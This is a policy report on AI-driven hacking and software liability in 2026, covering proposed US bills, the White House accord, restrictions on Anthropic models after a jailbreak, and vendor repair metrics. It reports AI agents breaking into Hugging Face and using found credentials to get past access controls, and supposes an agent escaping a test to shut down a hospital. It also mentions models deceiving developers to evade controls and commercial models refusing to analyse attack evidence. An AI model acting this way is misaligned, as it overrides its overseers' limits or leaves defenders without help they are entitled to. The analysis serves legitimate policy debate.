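The NSA had a conflict of interest in the later case. If it alone knew how to break a common form of encryption, it could read other people's traffic, including messages recorded years earlier. The public record doesn't show that the agency acted on this interest. It issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, and an earlier announcement might have told attackers where to look before operators had any instructions. A request for a pause could serve either to preserve the agency's advantage or to protect operators. The two companies found the weakness separately, which suggests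 that secrecy wouldn't have worked for long and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same thing.

People distrust the NSA on this subject because of its record. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a federal standard. In June 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA or CIA on altering such standards, but negotiators removed the ban from the final bill, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), an article on a partisan site.

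VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These actions go well beyond the voluntary early access in Executive Order 14409. The government is thus willing to restrain AI developers in secret, while most software vendors still have no general duty to fix their products.

### Whether secret flaws have slowed regulation

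No public record shows officials weakening a liability bill, a purchasing rule or a duty to repair after the NSA, the FBI or the Defense Department opposed it. Such a record would be good evidence that governments leave software insecure because their spies prefer it that way. Votes in which offensive agencies regularly defeated defensive ones would show how much influence those agencies have, but not that they used it against legislation. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often such votes happen or how many decisions agencies appeal. Because so much is classified, the lack of a public record doesn't show that the agencies stayed out of these debates.

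EU governments approved the Cyber Resilience Act even though their countries have intelligence agencies too, which counts against a simple version of the theory. Many proposed rules would also barely affect the agencies' work. A ban on default passwords and SQL injection would remove flaws that any criminal can find, but the NSA gets most of its advantage from flaws that others can't find. Requiring vendors to scan their code with the best available models and fix what they find could eliminate those flaws, so the agencies have more reason to resist this requirement than any of the older proposals.

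## Proposed new duties for AI developers, vendors and operators

The best-known 2026 bills on AI and hacking put duties on the companies that build AI models, not on the vendors of flawed software. Most proposals to put duties on vendors come from researchers. Under other proposals, governments would help operators and volunteer programmers fix flaws.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in US hacking law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally covers people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to attack anyone, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent.

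On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, it has two main rules:

- Anyone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if it recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- The agent's developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

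Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop the hacking, and Murphy said the heads of AI companies could go to prison.

It isn't clear whose recklessness matters under the first rule. People are reckless when they consciously ignore a serious risk, and a court can't easily determine what a program was conscious of. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley has described the target as users who deploy agents recklessly, a standard that a court could apply more easily.

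The rule for developers is close to ordinary negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the words "had reason to know" already make the rule fairly demanding, because a developer couldn't escape liability by never testing whether its agent can hack.

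Suppose an AI company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down the hospital through the flaw in the hospital's file-transfer program. The bill could make the company liable if its safeguards were poor. If a gang attacks the hospital with an open-weight model on its own computers, the gang is already committing a crime, and the model's developer may be in another country. The vendor that sold the flawed program would have no new duty in either case.

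The bill could also hurt defenders. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, and a developer facing prison would probably refuse more of these requests. Hugging Face has already had this problem. When it investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank. Congress could reduce the damage by protecting developers that give verified security staff fuller access.

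Congress had not passed the bill by early November. If it does not do so before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

### Other bills on AI models and agents

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The act would rely on private lawsuits, whereas two House bills from July would give officials power over the models.

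The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that the department considers too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), developers would also have to report incidents and build the means to carry out such orders. An order would not affect already downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

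The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent, catastrophic risk. It also defines safety incidents broadly. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists three kinds that count even if nobody is harmed: unauthorised access to the files that contain a model, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control over a model. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a software vendor to report a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

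A milder House bill would give NIST a year to write standards that help companies identify the AI agents on their networks. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press federal contract bidders to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The administration's preference for existing law

President Trump opposes new rules for AI and wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the technology needed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). His administration relies instead on voluntary promises and existing law.

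On 29 September, six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models for hacking and other dangers, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and let an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

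The administration has also set up a task force to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

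Existing law has the advantage that people can use it now. Ohm asked the senators for a stricter statute, but he also told them that centuries-old liability principles can adapt to new technology. Two lawsuits against OpenAI are testing that claim. A non-profit group has sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

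The main weakness is that hacking law requires intent. Contracts are another obstacle. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, much as software licences leave customers with most of their losses. But a hospital attacked by an escaped agent may never have agreed to any terms with the developer. It could also accuse the developer of trespass, as Delta did with CrowdStrike. Existing law may therefore help victims of runaway agents more than victims of flawed software.

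### The June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government has already imposed binding restrictions on a model developer. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing new models, the Commerce Secretary placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The reason was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Aspen Digital calls the measure an export ban, while the Congressional Research Service, apparently describing the same episode, writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

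Anthropic then published tests of the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital took this as an indirect criticism of the ban, since attackers could turn to other models. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind. A short suspension can still help if the developer uses it to fix a specific weakness. But defenders lose access too, and organisations that depend on a frontier model now need to plan for the government or the developer to withdraw it with little warning.

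### What duties on models can't do

Restricting a model doesn't remove any flaws from software. Project Glasswing shows how much work remains after a model has found them. By 22 May, Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects had produced these results, according to Aspen Digital:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as critical or high severity | 1,587 |
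| Of these, disclosed to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About one in seven of the disclosed flaws had a patch. Some disclosures were only weeks old, so the share has probably risen since. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. If the government had switched off the model on 23 May, another model could still have found the unpatched flaws.

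Supporters of rules for AI models have good reasons to want them. A few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator can monitor them more easily than thousands of software vendors. Restrictions on models can also give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Better software also wouldn't stop every agent that gets out of control. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used exposed credentials they had found to get past access controls, and a vendor can't prevent that by fixing its code. An AI developer is best placed to prevent accidents during its own tests, as a vendor is to fix its own product.

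### Release coverage

For vendors, Sistany proposes measuring what share of the flaws they have found they fix before shipping. Sistany calls this release coverage:

release coverage = flaws fixed before release / flaws identified before release

Suppose the file-transfer vendor confirms 100 flaws in a new version and fixes 60 before release. Its release coverage is 60%, and it knowingly ships the other 40. These are probably worse than average, because vendors tend to start with the flaws that are easiest to fix.

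The result depends on how the vendor counts. Sistany counts only confirmed flaws, and each one once, so that a vendor doesn't look worse for running five overlapping scanners. A workaround doesn't count as a fix because the flaw is still in the product. If ten of the 40 unfixed flaws had workarounds and the vendor counted them as fixed, its score would rise to 70%.

The vendor could also improve its score by looking for fewer flaws. Suppose the program really contains 200:

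| Vendor's approach | Flaws confirmed | Flaws fixed | Release coverage | Flaws left in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 100 | 60 | 60% | 140 |
| Narrower scan that finds mostly easy flaws | 50 | 45 | 90% | 155 |
| Better scan and more repairs | 160 | 80 | 50% | 120 |

A vendor can get the best score, say 90%, by running a narrower scan than its competitors, and still ship the most flaws. Sistany accepts that no better formula can solve this and would require vendors to publish the scan's scope and settings next to the score, so that buyers could see how narrow the search was.

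This duty would apply whenever a vendor releases a new version. Buyers could enforce it by refusing products that score below a threshold, or the vendor could require a named manager to accept the unfixed flaws in writing and set a date to review them. The measure works less well for online services that change every day, though it could apply whenever someone approves a change. It also treats all flaws equally unless the vendor reports serious ones separately. No figures have been published, so nobody knows what a normal score would be.

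### Why a duty to fix known flaws discourages looking

A law could go further and require vendors to repair every serious flaw they know about. Like the Solarium draft, though, it would reward vendors for not looking for flaws. In the earlier example, a vendor that skipped the scan would save $520,000 in scanning and repair costs and break no rule. Sistany calls this a tax on looking. The objection goes back to a 2004 paper by the security researcher Eric Rescorla.

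A compliance specialist whom Sistany consulted thought the incentives could work the other way. If vendors must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, they have a reason to fix it first. Sistany agrees, but replies that the rule only changes which flaws a vendor fixes first and doesn't give it more engineers. The rule also makes vendors concentrate on flaws that outsiders are likely to find, which may not be the most harmful.

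Sistany proposes an independent record of findings that the vendor cannot edit and that goes to someone outside the company, such as an auditor, a certification body or a buyer with a contractual right to the data. The automatic reporting behind CISA's Directive 26-04 already works somewhat like this, because a federal agency that stopped looking would leave a visible gap in the data.

Vendors would be harder to monitor. Their engineers could run an AI model outside the official scanning system and not report the results. The record would also be valuable to attackers. Sistany considers a vendor's own list of confirmed, unfixed flaws more useful to an attacker than the vendor's source code, and a central collection of such lists would be more useful still. The outside record could hold only counts and severity ratings while the vendor kept the technical details, but an auditor would then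 need access to those details to check that they matched the record.

The theory can be tested. Sistany predicts that if a law imposes duties based on knowledge without requiring an independent record, the companies it covers will report finding fewer flaws. If the number held steady, the theory would be wrong. The Cyber Resilience Act could provide some evidence from December 2027, when its ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws takes effect. That evidence would be imperfect because the Act also requires regular security testing.

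### Formal verification

Formal verification lets developers avoid some decisions about which flaws to fix before a deadline. Programmers write a precise specification of what the code must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. For example, a proof that a program never writes outside its allotted memory rules out every buffer overflow. AI is making such proofs easier to produce.

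But the specification can be wrong. If the designers of the file-transfer program decided to trust messages from a server that attackers can reach, a proof would confirm only that the program trusts those messages as intended. A vendor under pressure to ship can also weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, so Sistany wants companies to review every change to it as carefully as a change to the code. Verification is hard to add to old programs written without a specification in mind, so it would help mostly with new code.

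### Continuous assessment and the two-robot experiment

Mayoral-Vilches wants the EU to stop relying on a single assessment before a product goes on sale. Instead, an AI agent under human supervision would keep attacking and defending the product as attackers' abilities improved. Mayoral-Vilches recommends three legal changes. Certificates would need regular renewal or constant monitoring. Assessors would test products against a published, regularly updated description of what attackers can do. A large change in those abilities would trigger a new assessment, even if the product had not changed. The authorities that enforce the Cyber Resilience Act would presumably enforce the new duties too.

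To test the idea, an AI agent attacked two robots, first undefended and then with a product called the Robot Immune System:

| | Unitree G1 humanoid | Hookii lawn mower |
|---|---|---|
| Main weakness | A flaw in the Bluetooth setup and encryption keys that every robot of this type shares | 38 flaws, which together let an attacker override the safety controls |
| Attacker's success, undefended | 79% of its objectives | 75% |
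| Attacker's success, defended | 14% | 8% |
| Attacker detected | Within 8 seconds | Within 12 seconds |

The attacker never gained full control of the defended robots. This is a large effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The Robot Immune System combines an AI agent with ordinary protections such as a firewall, and the experiment compared the whole package with no defence at all. Mayoral-Vilches describes the timings as illustrative and has a commercial interest in the product. Blocking attacks on two robots also doesn't show that a regulator could run a continuous certification scheme for thousands of products.

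Other evidence is less one-sided. In 23 simulated contests between AI attackers and defenders, the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers got in 28.3% of the time. But when defenders also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The results suggest AI can help defenders keep up with attackers, but not that it gives them a clear advantage.

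Continuous assessment would be expensive for small manufacturers, though Mayoral-Vilches cites a test in which a small model running on local hardware defended as well as a frontier model. Attackers could also try to take over the defending agent. A sensible first step would be to fund independent trials that compare an AI defender with ordinary security measures.

### A coordinated repair campaign

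Hathaway calls for a repair effort that would bring together governments, vendors, operators and emergency response organisations. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, it would also need sustained investment in automated repair. This call for action creates no legal duty, so no regulator would enforce it.

The plan makes most sense if the current surge in software flaws is a backlog that people can clear. Decades of rushed development have left many old mistakes, and fixing them might bring the workload back down. But Hathaway also warns about the risks of AI-assisted code. If AI adds new flaws as quickly as people remove old ones, a temporary campaign won't be enough.

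Helping open-source maintainers is an obvious place to begin, because many are volunteers and large vendors depend on their code. Suppose each of the 455 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed but maintainers hadn't yet patched took an engineer two weeks to fix, at $5,000 a week. Fixing them all would cost about $4.6m, slightly more than the $4m Anthropic gave to open-source security groups. That is small compared with the harm one serious flaw can cause, though engineers who know the code may be harder to find than the money.

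Several industry projects, including Patch the Planet and Alpha-Omega, already scan and patch open-source code. Aspen Digital wants the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to coordinate with them to avoid duplicating work. It also points out that most of these projects don't give maintainers a say in how they are run, even though maintainers have to review each patch and deal with any problems it causes.

Hospitals and utilities need different help. Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to make security tools easier for them to obtain, and Aspen Digital recommends that CISA publish a catalogue of suitable AI models and the software needed to run them. The proposal also includes training and worked examples, because a small hospital is hardly safer with a list of 500 possible flaws if nobody there can check them. Local volunteer groups and university security clinics could help with the checking. CISA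 would have to organise this with far fewer staff than it had at the start of 2025.

These duties don't help with products that no longer receive patches. If a file-transfer vendor has gone out of business, a hospital that uses its program can only replace it or cut it off from other systems. A rule requiring hospitals to replace unsupported systems would be simple to enforce, but without funding it might take money from patient care. Governments could pay to replace the most dangerous systems first, such as those that outsiders can reach over the internet.

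### Fix rates in contracts

Operators could demand release coverage figures without waiting for a law. Directive 26-04 already tells federal agencies to review their contracts, and Sistany considers this the fastest way to influence what vendors ship. A contract for the file-transfer program might require the vendor to:

- scan each new version with a named type of AI model;
- report how many flaws it confirmed and how many it fixed;
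- fix at least 95% of the serious ones before release;
- let an auditor check the figures.

Such a term would avoid some weaknesses of the old attestation form. A number is easier to check than a promise of good faith, and a vendor that knowingly gave a federal agency a false number could be liable under the False Claims Act. The budget office's January 2026 memo leaves each agency free to ask for such a term.

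A vendor might refuse a small customer's contract terms or charge more for them, and separate terms for each agency would add paperwork. If several large agencies or hospital groups agreed on one standard term, smaller buyers could copy it. Contracts can do little about an old version that the vendor no longer updates.

### The case for industry leadership

The strongest argument for leaving most of this to industry is speed. The Cyber Resilience Act will have taken more than five years from proposal to full application. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview, and by late May its partner companies had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software. In July, Nvidia and other companies announced an alliance to give defenders open security tools. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a similar argument for the September accord, saying it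 didn't need a law or an international agreement "that could take years", according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*.

Companies know their products better than officials do and can change their methods when a new AI model appears. A detailed mandate written in early 2026 might have required scanning tools that were obsolete by summer.

The argument that mandates are unnecessary is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. AI companies gain customers and good publicity when their models find flaws, but vendors bear little of the loss when they leave those flaws unfixed. The White House accord covers six AI companies and does not require any vendor to repair software. Glasswing's partners are mostly large organisations with reputations to protect, so their conduct is weak evidence of how smaller vendors would behave. Industry leaders could support their case against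 mandates by publishing their release coverage. Anthropic has published how many flaws Glasswing found but not the underlying data.

### Speed, legislation and old software

The proposals differ most in what they could do for software that is already in use:

| Proposal | Who must act | New law needed? | Likely speed | Effect on old software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | AI developers and users of agents | Yes | Uncertain | May prevent some attacks but leaves the flaws |
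| Existing liability law | AI developers, after harm | No | Available now, but lawsuits are slow | Same |
| Release coverage in contracts | Vendors | No | As contracts come up for review | Little, unless the vendor still releases updates |
| Duty to fix known flaws, with an independent record | Vendors | Yes | Years | Could cover products still under support |
| Formal verification | Vendors | No | Slow | Very little |
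| Continuous assessment | Vendors and assessors | Yes, for binding rules | Years | Depends on whether the law covers existing products |
| Repair campaign | Governments, vendors and operators | Not for coordination, but probably for large new funding | Months | Direct, if someone can still write a patch |
| Replacement of unsupported systems | Operators and public funders | Probably, for funding | Months to years | Removes the old software |
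| Industry-led scanning and repair | AI companies and vendors | No | Already under way | Depends on what companies choose to fix |

Several of these measures work better together. A repair campaign could start quickly and fix the worst existing flaws, while contract terms would give vendors a reason to ship fewer new ones. The contracts would also produce the figures legislators need to set a realistic duty. If vendors typically fixed 95% of their serious flaws before release, a law requiring that rate would cost them little, but if they fixed 40%, the same law could stop many releases.

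Old software that no longer has a vendor is the hardest case. Sistany expects the move to safer methods to take about a decade, but attackers can already search old programs for flaws. Public money for replacements could shorten that period, but Executive Order 14409 came with none.
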